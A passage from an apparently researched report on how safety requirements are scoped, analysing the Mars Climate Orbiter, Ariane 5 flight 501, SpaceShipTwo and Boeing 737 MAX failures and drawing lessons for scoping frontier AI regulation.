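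This wrong exclusion also left very little trace, because there was no clause to misread and apparently nobody argued that the program was unimportant. People failed to ask how much depended on it. The operations group had no mission assurance manager, whose job would have included making sure the file met its specification. The board also found that managers had accepted large budget and staff cuts and paid more attention to cost and schedule than to risk.

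### The same program under today's rules

A project submitting Small Forces under NPR 7150.2D would first have to choose a class for it. Class A is mainly for spacecraft that carry people, and the orbiter had no crew. Class B covers robotic spacecraft and the ground software they need to achieve their main objectives. Class B would most likely apply, because the orbiter could not reach its orbit without accurate navigation. But a manager who saw Small Forces as a data-processing tool might call it mission support software and put it in Class C, which has lighter requirements. That would repeat the mistake of 1999, except that the technical authorities would now have to check the choice.

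In Class B, the main requirements would apply as follows.

| Requirement | Would it apply? | Effect on Small Forces |
|---|---|---|
| Record every default requirement in the matrix | Yes | Skipping a required test would need a written reason and signatures |
| Rating of the developer's methods (SWE-032) | Yes, for Classes A and B | Lockheed Martin would need a rating under CMMI, a standard scale for how well an organisation manages its development work |
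| Independent verification and validation (SWE-141) | Only if the mission is one of those NASA selects for it | People outside the development team would check the program |
| Software assurance and safety standard | Yes | Assurance staff would confirm that the right people had approved each change |
| Cybersecurity requirements | Probably | No effect on the units error |
| Consent of the people at risk | No | The program endangered a spacecraft and not a person |

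Independent verification is the requirement most likely to have caught the error, but it has an additional scoping rule. The orbiter was a low-cost mission, so it might not have qualified for independent verification.

Suppose it did qualify, but the project fell behind schedule and wanted to skip the independent check. The project manager would mark the change in the matrix, send it to the centre's technical authorities and raise it with the chief engineer's and safety offices at headquarters. If the centre's authorities approved, the manager would take the reasons back to headquarters for a final decision. Several people outside the project would have to accept in writing that nobody independent would check software used to steer the orbiter. In 1999, the investigators could not tell whether the check had been done.

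The process has limits here too. NASA's safety standard applies to JPL and other contractors only to the extent that their contracts require it. A signed matrix shows that somebody promised to test a program, but the test could still compare the wrong numbers. The orbiter's project had a correct specification, but the developers did not follow it.

Small Forces' software class could also become outdated. The original plan was to turn the orbiter over every day, so the thrusters would have fired less often and an error in the program would have done less damage. When the engineers dropped the turns, the mission came to depend much more on the program. Under revision B, a change like that could have obliged the technical authorities to reconsider any requirements the project had relaxed. The current rules don't require them to do so, though the handbook advises it.

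## Ariane 5 flight 501: flight data left out of a specification

Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket three years before NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, and for nearly the opposite reason. The supplier of the rocket's guidance unit followed its specification, but the specification left out the rocket's planned flight path.

Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four science satellites, according to *Flight 501 failure* (1996) by the European Space Agency (ESA). It broke up less than a minute later. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported that July. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) put the cost of the failure at 288 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro.

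### How the rocket lost its guidance

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Ariane 5's main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a standby.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the loss to an alignment function, which works out how the inertial reference unit is oriented before launch. The function kept running in flight, although its results mean nothing once the rocket moves. One result, the horizontal bias, depends on horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion caused an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down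 its processor after any such error.

| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| 7.5 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| About 37 | The main computer reads the active unit's error data as flight data and swings the nozzles to their limits |
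| 39 | The rocket turns too sharply, breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped by itself |

The cause is well established. Search teams recovered both units, and investigators read the error from the units' memory. The Board then reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory.

The standby unit protected the rocket only against independent faults. If each unit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random hardware fault, both would fail on about one flight in a million. But two units that run the same software on nearly the same data will make the same error. Lions blamed a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". The engineers had in effect left software faults out of the backup plan's scope.

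### A function that Ariane 5 did not need

The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. If controllers stopped an earlier Ariane's countdown in its last nine seconds, the rocket could miss a short launch window because a normal realignment took 45 minutes or more. Engineers therefore kept the function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for ground equipment to take back control. This proved useful once, on a 1989 flight.

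Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for "commonality", and Lions presumes that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That caution is often sensible because any change can introduce a new error, but leaving the software alone was safe only if Ariane 5 used it under the same conditions as Ariane 4.

The requirement may have been out of date even on Ariane 4. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) discusses a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board. The Board's best guess was that the failed calculation dated from an older unit with mechanical gyroscopes and made little sense with the laser gyroscopes that replaced them. O'Halloran also doubted that engineers could have known early in the Ariane 5 programme that the quick realignment would be useless, because later design decisions may have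 made it so. If he is right, keeping the function was reasonable at first, and the mistake was failing to reconsider it later, as also happened with the orbiter's Small Forces program when engineers dropped the daily turns.

Ladkin concludes that the project reused an old requirement rather than old software. This is true of the move from mechanical to laser gyroscopes, for which engineers wrote new code, but it is less convincing for the move to Ariane 5, because its unit had practically the same software as Ariane 4's.

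### Four variables protected, three not

The unit's designers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk in conversions to integers. They protected four and left three exposed, including the horizontal bias.

The designers did not protect every variable because each check takes processing time, and the unit's processor had a maximum workload target of 80%. A guidance computer needs spare capacity to deliver its results on time. The designers reasoned that the three unprotected variables either had physical limits or would stay far below the maximum. According to Lions, project partners "at several contractual levels" made the decision jointly.

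The margin probably was large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and its horizontal bias passed the limit about 29 seconds after lift-off. Suppose, as a simplification, that the value grows steadily and in proportion to horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4, when the alignment function stopped about 39.5 seconds after lift-off, the value would have reached

(39.5 / 29.2) / 5 ≈ 27% of the limit.

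A designer who saw such a figure might well have used the processor time for another variable. But the figure depends on the rocket's trajectory, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The designers had not fully worked out what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, even for Ariane 4.

The software could easily have prevented the overflow by capping the value at 32,767. This would have done no harm because nobody needed the result in flight.

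### The trajectory and the missing test

The partners also agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's requirements and specification. Lions does not give their reason. They may have regarded the unit as a proven measuring instrument that would work on any rocket. Furniss, in *Flight International*, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with it. FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* attributes its use on Ariane 5 to cost.

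This omission did the most damage, because engineers use a specification to decide what to test. They rigorously tested the unit in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, which the Board attributes mainly to the specification not requiring the unit to work with that trajectory.

No laboratory can reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers could have run such a test by feeding simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. Lions states without qualification that this test would have exposed the fault, whether the supplier ran it or the customer ran it before accepting the unit.

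ESA's *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation* (1996), published on launch day, described a vehicle "each of whose elements had been tested on the ground". This was true of the inertial units, but their tests had not simulated Ariane 5's trajectory.

### A simulator in place of the real units

The project had another chance to find the fault in its closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer steered the rocket through a complete simulated mission and each command affected the data it received next. These runs covered normal flight, disturbed flight and equipment failures. They used many pieces of real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units.

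The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. The project reversed this in 1992 for four reasons.

| Reason for using a model | Why the real units were still worth including |
|---|---|
| The units should count as fully qualified from their own tests | Those tests did not include Ariane 5's trajectory |
| The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check navigation | Engineers could check precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation |
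| Only a model could imitate failures of the units | Engineers could have used the model for failures and the real units for normal flight |
| The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which made connecting them harder and less precise | A less precise run would still have put flight data through the real software |

Lions accepts the four reasons as technically valid but argues that the project gave up too much for accuracy, because a system simulation should also show that all the parts work together on their intended mission. The Board says that including the real units in this simulation "could" have revealed the failure, which is slightly more cautious than what it says about testing the unit alone.

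The first reason is the weakest. The project's policy required each level of testing to check what the previous level could not, and engineers could replace a real part with a simulator only after carefully checking that earlier tests covered everything necessary. The system testers relied on the unit's own tests, but those tests followed a specification that omitted Ariane 5's trajectory. As a result, the unit's real software did not process Ariane 5 flight data until the launch.

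### Why the reviews did not catch it

All the major partners, along with outside experts, reviewed the project at every level and dealt with thousands of potential problems, but this one would have been hard for a reviewer to find. The source code gave no justification for leaving three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation unintentionally hid the assumption from outsiders. The unit's specification also listed no limits on its use. If it had given a maximum horizontal velocity, someone could have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

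The unit's software had also received less attention than the main computer's, although it could destroy the rocket. The Board's outline of the testing process has a separate stage for software qualification, but lists only the main computer's program under it. De Dalmau and Gigou, in *Ariane-5*, an account from ESA's launcher department, explain that the project treated each piece of equipment as a whole, so it did not study the software inside in the same detail.

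The companies that made the decisions also took part in the reviews, so to catch the flaw, they had to find it in reasoning they had already accepted. Agreement among many partners was therefore not an independent check like the one NASA's technical authorities provide. "We are all at fault," CNES chairman Alain Bensoussan said, as Furniss reported.

### Le Lann's case against the software diagnosis

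The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann (1996), a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that this blamed the wrong people. In his view, the real faults were in systems engineering, the work of defining what a whole system must do and dividing it into parts that others can build.

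He argues that a programmer could not have known the correct range without being told. A programmer can choose the size of a variable used only inside a program, but the horizontal bias depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways, which the launcher's designers know. Le Lann imagines the same conversion built into a chip with the same amount of space for the result. The rocket would still have failed, and the Board would have called it a hardware error.

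He finds that the Ariane 5 specification omitted the values that depended on the rocket's motion and their ranges, the requirement that alignment stop at lift-off, and the ways the inertial units might fail. He proposes writing a complete specification and proving that the design satisfies it before anyone builds the parts.

Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, later attributed the failure to a single omission, the missing instruction to stop alignment after lift-off. Only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that the instruction was needed. Without it, he argues, the project had built software for an imaginary rocket halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. On the next two flights, alignment was switched off after lift-off, and the failure did not recur.

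Le Lann is right about where the necessary knowledge lay. The Board's findings support him, since it reported the agreement to leave trajectory data out of the specification and acknowledged that the supplier was following its specification in making the unit shut down. But he exaggerates his disagreement with the Board, which also recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and giving the partners clearer responsibilities. His proposed proofs also depend on correct inputs. If the partners had supplied Ariane 4's range of velocities, engineers could have proved the design correct for Ariane 4 instead of Ariane 5. Le Lann answers that his method would have made someone ask for Ariane 5's range explicitly, which is probably its main benefit here.

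Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that each reused module should come with a precise statement of the conditions it needs. In an article on the debate, Ladkin classifies the failure as a requirements error, as Le Lann does, but agrees that programmers should document the ranges their code assumes. Reviewers could then see these assumptions, although they could still overlook them.

### What the Board recommended

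The Board made 14 recommendations, several of which would have changed what the project left out. ESA and CNES turned all 14 into a plan with more than 40 items, which de Dalmau and Gigou describe.

| Problem | Recommendation | Response by ESA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| The specification left out the trajectory | Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | Planned to simulate actual trajectories on the unit's electronics |
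| The simulations left out the real units | Use as much real equipment as feasible, and simulate the complete mission before every flight | Connected the unit's actual processor to the simulation facility |
| An unnecessary function ran in flight | Switch alignment off after lift-off, and run nothing in flight without a need | Removed every function from the unit that it did not use in flight |
| Nobody checked the assumed range of a variable | Identify the code's implicit assumptions and compare them with the limits on the equipment's use | Decided to record the flight limits of all on-board software |
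| Equipment software received less scrutiny | Review the software in each item separately, and reconsider which parts are critical | Gave the company that integrates the launcher a say over each program's specification and tests |

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also advises bringing in reviewers from outside the project and having them consider "the substance of arguments", not merely confirm that someone did the checks. A reviewer who asked why the horizontal bias had a large margin would have needed the trajectory to judge the answer.

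The agencies also changed how the levels of testing fit together. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised "overlaps and deliberate redundancy" between tests of the equipment, the rocket's stages and the whole system. This costs more than testing everything once, but a later test can still cover something that an earlier test was wrongly assumed to have covered.

### When earlier evidence still counts

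Leveson lists software reuse without a suitable safety analysis among the recurring factors in spacecraft accidents. Reuse can still be a good decision. Ariane 4's flights were evidence that the inertial unit worked, and a newly designed unit would have had no flight record.

But that evidence applied only to flights like Ariane 4's. A unit that failed at random on 5% of flights would have only about a 5% chance of completing 57 without a failure, so the record suggests a failure rate below roughly 5% on such flights. It cannot support any rate for Ariane 5, and another hundred successful flights on the old trajectory would not have changed that, because no Ariane 4 flight had taken the horizontal bias near its limit.

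A project should therefore compare the old test conditions with the new ones before skipping a test that a part has already passed. An earlier vibration test still counts if the new rocket doesn't shake the unit harder or in a different way. For the inertial unit, comparing the two rockets' horizontal velocities would have shown a fivefold difference, and the project could then have tested that one change.

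AI developers reuse evidence in a similar way. For example, Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is sound evidence about the kinds of use the earlier tests covered. If those tests had covered only single users working with one copy of the model, and users later ran Opus 5.5 in large teams of agents, Anthropic would need new evidence.

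## SpaceShipTwo and the Boeing 737 MAX: hazard analysis waived or set too low

The designers of Ariane 5's guidance unit listed the variables that might overflow. In a hazard analysis, engineers make a similar list of what could go wrong with a whole vehicle, judge how bad and how likely each event is, and decide what to do about it. The analysis works as a scoping rule because engineers do no further work on a hazard missing from the list and less work on one rated mild. Before the SpaceShipTwo accident of 2014, the developer left human error off its list and the regulator waived the requirement to include it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, Boeing listed the hazard but rated it too low.

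### The early unlocking of SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane for space tourists, which the aircraft developer Scaled Composites was building and testing for Virgin Galactic. A carrier aircraft released it at about 46,000 feet, and it then fired its rocket. Its "feather", a pair of tail booms, rotated upwards by 60 degrees for re-entry to slow the craft and keep it stable. Locks held the feather down for the rest of the flight.

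The copilot was supposed to open the locks at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), while the rocket was still firing. This was a safety measure, because a craft that climbed to its full height with jammed locks would have to re-enter with its feather down. But near the speed of sound, the forces on the feather overpower the actuators that move it, so only the locks hold it in place.

On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo's copilot unlocked the feather just after Mach 0.8, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*. The feather rose by itself, and the craft broke up about 13 seconds after its release. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

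The Space Review notes that this was the first flight on which the crew had to unlock the feather under rocket power. The copilot also had to call out Mach 0.8 and read out the stabiliser angle before unlocking at Mach 1.4. Air & Space Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error, and a Lapse in Safety Culture* points out that no warning system guarded against unlocking too early.

### A hazard analysis without human error

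A company that wants to test a craft like SpaceShipTwo in the United States needs an experimental permit from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's rules (14 CFR 437.55(a)), the applicant must identify each hazard, reduce its risk, and check that the measures work.

Scaled did not identify human or software errors as causes of hazards. According to the FAA's notice in the Federal Register (2013), Scaled reasoned that its existing precautions (redundant design, flight and maintenance procedures, and crew training) would prevent those hazards.

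This reasoning is circular, because a hazard analysis is supposed to test whether the precautions are good enough. If Scaled had listed "copilot unlocks the feather too early", it would have had to name a safeguard and show that it worked. The European Commission avoids this mistake by disregarding safeguards when it decides whether an AI model poses systemic risk.

### The FAA's waiver

*Virgin SpaceShipTwo Breakup NTSB Meeting* (2015) reports that the FAA granted the permit and renewed it once before recognising the problem. In July 2013 the FAA waived the requirement to analyse hazards from software and human error. This was a waiver rather than tailoring because nobody replaced the missing analysis with an equivalent one. collectSPACE (2015) reports that Scaled neither asked for the waiver nor contributed to it. Scaled therefore never had to describe the added risk, which a NASA project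 would have to do.

The FAA may waive a permit requirement if doing so serves the public interest and does not endanger public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. It gave several reasons for thinking the public would be safe.

| The FAA's reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crews trained in a simulator that ran 1.4 times faster than real flight, and in other aircraft | The copilot faced vibration and loads that he had not recently experienced |
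| Scaled changed only one parameter at a time between flights | The crew had to unlock the feather under rocket power for the first time |
| Either pilot could correct the other's error | The craft broke up 13 seconds after release, which left almost no time for a correction |
| Two chase planes could report visible faults | No report could have come in time |
| The permit, and so the waiver, lasted only a year | The accident came more than 15 months after the FAA signed the waiver |
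| Scaled flew over an area with about three people per square mile during powered ascent | Debris fell over five miles and hurt nobody on the ground |

The last reason was correct, and it mattered most because the legal test concerns harm to the public. The FAA was right that an accident would not harm the public, but it did not consider whether the two people on board would be safe. NASA's process would have required their agreement or their representative's.

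The argument from the waiver's short duration was weaker. The FAA reasoned that errors could build up over time without a full analysis, but not within a year. collectSPACE refers to "waivers", so the FAA apparently extended the first one. A time limit offers little protection if the regulator can renew a waiver without requiring the missing analysis.

*Virgin SpaceShipTwo Breakup NTSB Meeting* reports that the FAA also failed to ensure that Scaled was taking the precautions on which the waiver depended. The NTSB listed the FAA's "missed opportunities" in evaluating hazard analyses and waivers among the safety issues, but the probable cause it named was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could destroy the craft. The waiver removed one chance to correct that failure, though even with a complete analysis, Scaled might have decided that training was a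 sufficient safeguard, and the FAA might have agreed.

Virgin later designed a mechanism that automatically prevents the crew from unlocking the feather at the wrong time. The NTSB recommended that the FAA build a database of lessons from commercial space accidents.

### How a severity rating decides what a function needs

Christopher Hart, who chaired the NTSB during the SpaceShipTwo investigation, later led the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined how the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows how much depends on the rating a manufacturer gives to a failure.

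An airliner's manufacturer rates each failure by its effect. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be and the more evidence the manufacturer needs. The customary limits are below.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Example from the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | The flight-control function MCAS stops working |
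| Major | Less control or redundancy, or a higher workload | 1 in 100,000 | MCAS activates wrongly in normal flight |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | MCAS fails in conditions the aircraft rarely meets |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | One angle-of-attack sensor fails while the other gives false readings |

A manufacturer does not have to calculate the probability of a failure rated minor. If a failure is rated catastrophic, no single fault may cause it, so the manufacturer usually has to add a second sensor or computer. Like the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks, severity ratings let a function rated just below a level escape that level's requirements.

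Suppose 300 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 900,000 hours in total. A failure at the maximum rate allowed for "major" failures would occur nine times a year. At the maximum rate allowed for "catastrophic" failures, it would occur about once in 1,100 years. Nine failures a year are acceptable only if crews can handle practically all of them.

Whether a system meets its failure limit also depends on how the manufacturer calculates the rate. For the hazardous MCAS failure, Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant conditions a thousandth of the time. MCAS could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, not for calculating how often a system may fail.

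### Why Boeing rated MCAS as "major"

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, the nose tended to rise when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tailplane to bring the nose down.

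The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS doing this when it shouldn't in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the tailplane as far as it could. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would see the trim wheel turning, notice the nose dropping or feel the control column getting heavier. They would then correct the problem with the ordinary controls and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway tailplane, which includes switching off its electric motor.

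Boeing also assumed that the pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to respond. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study of active airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not.

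In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to a congressional investigation reported by Fortune (2020). If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, MCAS could not have depended on a single sensor.

Boeing's simulator tests made the pilots' task easier than it would be in reality. The engineers moved the tailplane directly, without simulating the fault that might cause it to move. In the two crashes, it moved because of a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. The same false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account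 for the effect of these alerts on pilots' responses.

### One sensor

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. A false reading from the sensor in use was enough to activate MCAS.

A short calculation shows how much this design asked of pilots. The rate at which aircraft are lost is the rate of wrong activations multiplied by the share that crews fail to handle. Suppose wrong activations occur at the limit for a major failure, once in 100,000 hours. To keep losses to one in a billion hours, crews could fail in only one case in 10,000:

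10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9.

The NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS. One landed safely and the other two crashed. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with 9,999 successes in 10,000.

Boeing did examine sensor failures in a separate analysis of single and multiple faults, but it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated this catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from just one sensor dangerous, and that is much more common. If each sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both do so in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Showing that a double failure is rare enough therefore does not establish whether a single failure is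 safe.

A different classification might also have ruled out the design. Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of an existing function that adjusts the tailplane as speed changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not exclude the possibility that MCAS and related functions served as a stall protection system, and thought they might also count as a stall identification system. Under FAA guidance, a stall identification system would be unacceptable if a single failure could trigger it.

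### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, and each activation could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable stall behaviour at low speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those speeds. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tailplane has to move further in slower air to have the same effect.

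The new limit made a slow response by the pilots much more costly.

| Limit per activation | Time to reach it at 0.27 degrees per second | Movement after 4 seconds | Movement after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 degrees | 2.2 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| 2.5 degrees | 9.3 seconds | 1.1 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, the tailplane stopped within four seconds, so it made little difference whether a pilot responded in four seconds or ten. Under the new limit, the tailplane moved more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four. On the two accident flights, the first activations lasted about nine and ten seconds, long enough for the tailplane to move the full 2.5 degrees.

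If the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each of them. If a crew instead recovered only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the tailplane would be 3 degrees out of position after three activations.

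On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly towards the end. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the captain only partly corrected the first activation. The crew then apparently switched off the tailplane's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. Shortly before the crash, the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS activated once more.

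After the 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the rating, according to the NTSB. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment, and it saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version of the software. Boeing considered a revision unnecessary because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

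The two accounts are consistent because Boeing checked the rating again without repeating the analysis that might have shown it was wrong. The simulator check relied on the same assumptions about pilots. Boeing also treated high speed as critical without considering when MCAS could now act. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, when they had little height to lose.

It was hard for the FAA to notice, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds, and descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents. The FAA had at first kept review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

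Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version of it. But the tanker's version had settings only for high speeds, and as with Ariane 5's guidance unit, the earlier record applied only to similar conditions.

### The changed-product rule

The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the areas it changed or affected meet the latest standards. The manufacturer may keep an older standard if the change is not significant, if the area is unaffected, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A manufacturer that fits a new engine therefore doesn't have to prove again that an unaltered door is safe.

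In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, so Boeing needed one of the other grounds to keep any older standard. One standard it wanted to keep covered crew alerts, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Full compliance with the newer standard would probably have meant installing a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common in new airliners since 1982.

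Boeing warned in a June 2012 presentation that compliance with the new standard would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and a significant training burden for airlines that flew older 737s. It planned to argue that the standard was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the safety it would add, and the FAA accepted the argument.

The MAX therefore had to meet only some parts of the crew-alerting standard. It did not have to give pilots timely cues through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, or prevent inappropriate and unnecessary alerts. On both accident flights, a false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall. The crews lacked the kind of protection that the exception waived, although the committee's staff say only that some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion.

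Boeing also argued that, without the exceptions, pilots who moved between the 737 NG and the MAX might be confused. This assumed that MAX pilots would already know the older model, an assumption the Joint Authorities Technical Review found unwarranted. Air Canada, for example, had bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

The rule also has a less obvious gap, because it covers changes and the areas they affect but not unchanged parts that can affect a change. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they fell outside the review. But MCAS depended on them, so a false reading that had been a manageable nuisance on the 737 NG could now make the tailplane push the nose down.

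Another rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use the cockpit equipment. The MAX's certification record suggests that the rule applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a function that had to comply, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

Experts disagree about whether a full new certification would have prevented the crashes. A special committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a range of stakeholders and reported that all the experts thought a new certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the aircraft would have had to meet many safety rules introduced since 1967.

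A new certificate might well have left the MCAS rating unchanged, because FAA guidance allowed the same assumptions about pilots for new aircraft and Boeing used them for all its models. But it would have removed the exception for crew alerts and required Boeing to examine the sensors together with everything that relied on them.

### What the investigators blamed

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the accident investigations. The American and international reviews dealt mainly with how Boeing and the FAA had approved the aircraft. The NTSB's 2019 report did not name a probable cause.

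The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the 737 MAX crashes to technical design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA. Its staff described pilot confusion as a contributing factor in both crashes and blamed commercial pressure for many of Boeing's decisions. They thought certifying the MAX as a derivative had encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition, but did not say the changed-product rule alone caused the crashes.

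The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, but it criticised the rule for not requiring them to examine how changes interact across the whole aircraft.

The MCAS rating was a different kind of failure. MCAS would have faced much stricter requirements if Boeing had rated it correctly, so the main mistake was Boeing's misjudgment of how pilots would respond. Scoping made that mistake worse, because the "major" rating exempted MCAS from the requirements that might have exposed the misjudgment.

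### The reforms

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019. That September, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers of the MAX and all other US-certified airliners to consider every alert a fault might produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. The NTSB also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

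The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed reversing the presumption in the changed-product rule. The FAA would treat the whole aircraft as affected by a change until the manufacturer showed otherwise, and would examine parts that affect a change. This would bring unchanged sensors back under FAA review. Manufacturers would have more work, though the reviewers wanted the depth of each assessment to match the effect of the change.

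The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues with the original aircraft. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required any airliner certified more than two years later to have a modern crew-alerting system, even if it was a derivative of an older model. When the two years ended, Boeing was still waiting for approval of two more versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the MAX's angle-of-attack system and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings.

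## Proposals for setting the scope of AI rules differently

After the 737 MAX crashes, reviewers wanted the FAA to treat a whole aircraft as affected by a change until the manufacturer showed otherwise. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a similar case for AI, arguing that frontier AI law should cover large developers and all their risky activities rather than particular models. Other proposals still target models but add capability tests, allow the threshold to change, or give someone outside the company a role in deciding which models are covered.

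### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. The law can then apply to every model a covered developer has, including small and unreleased ones.

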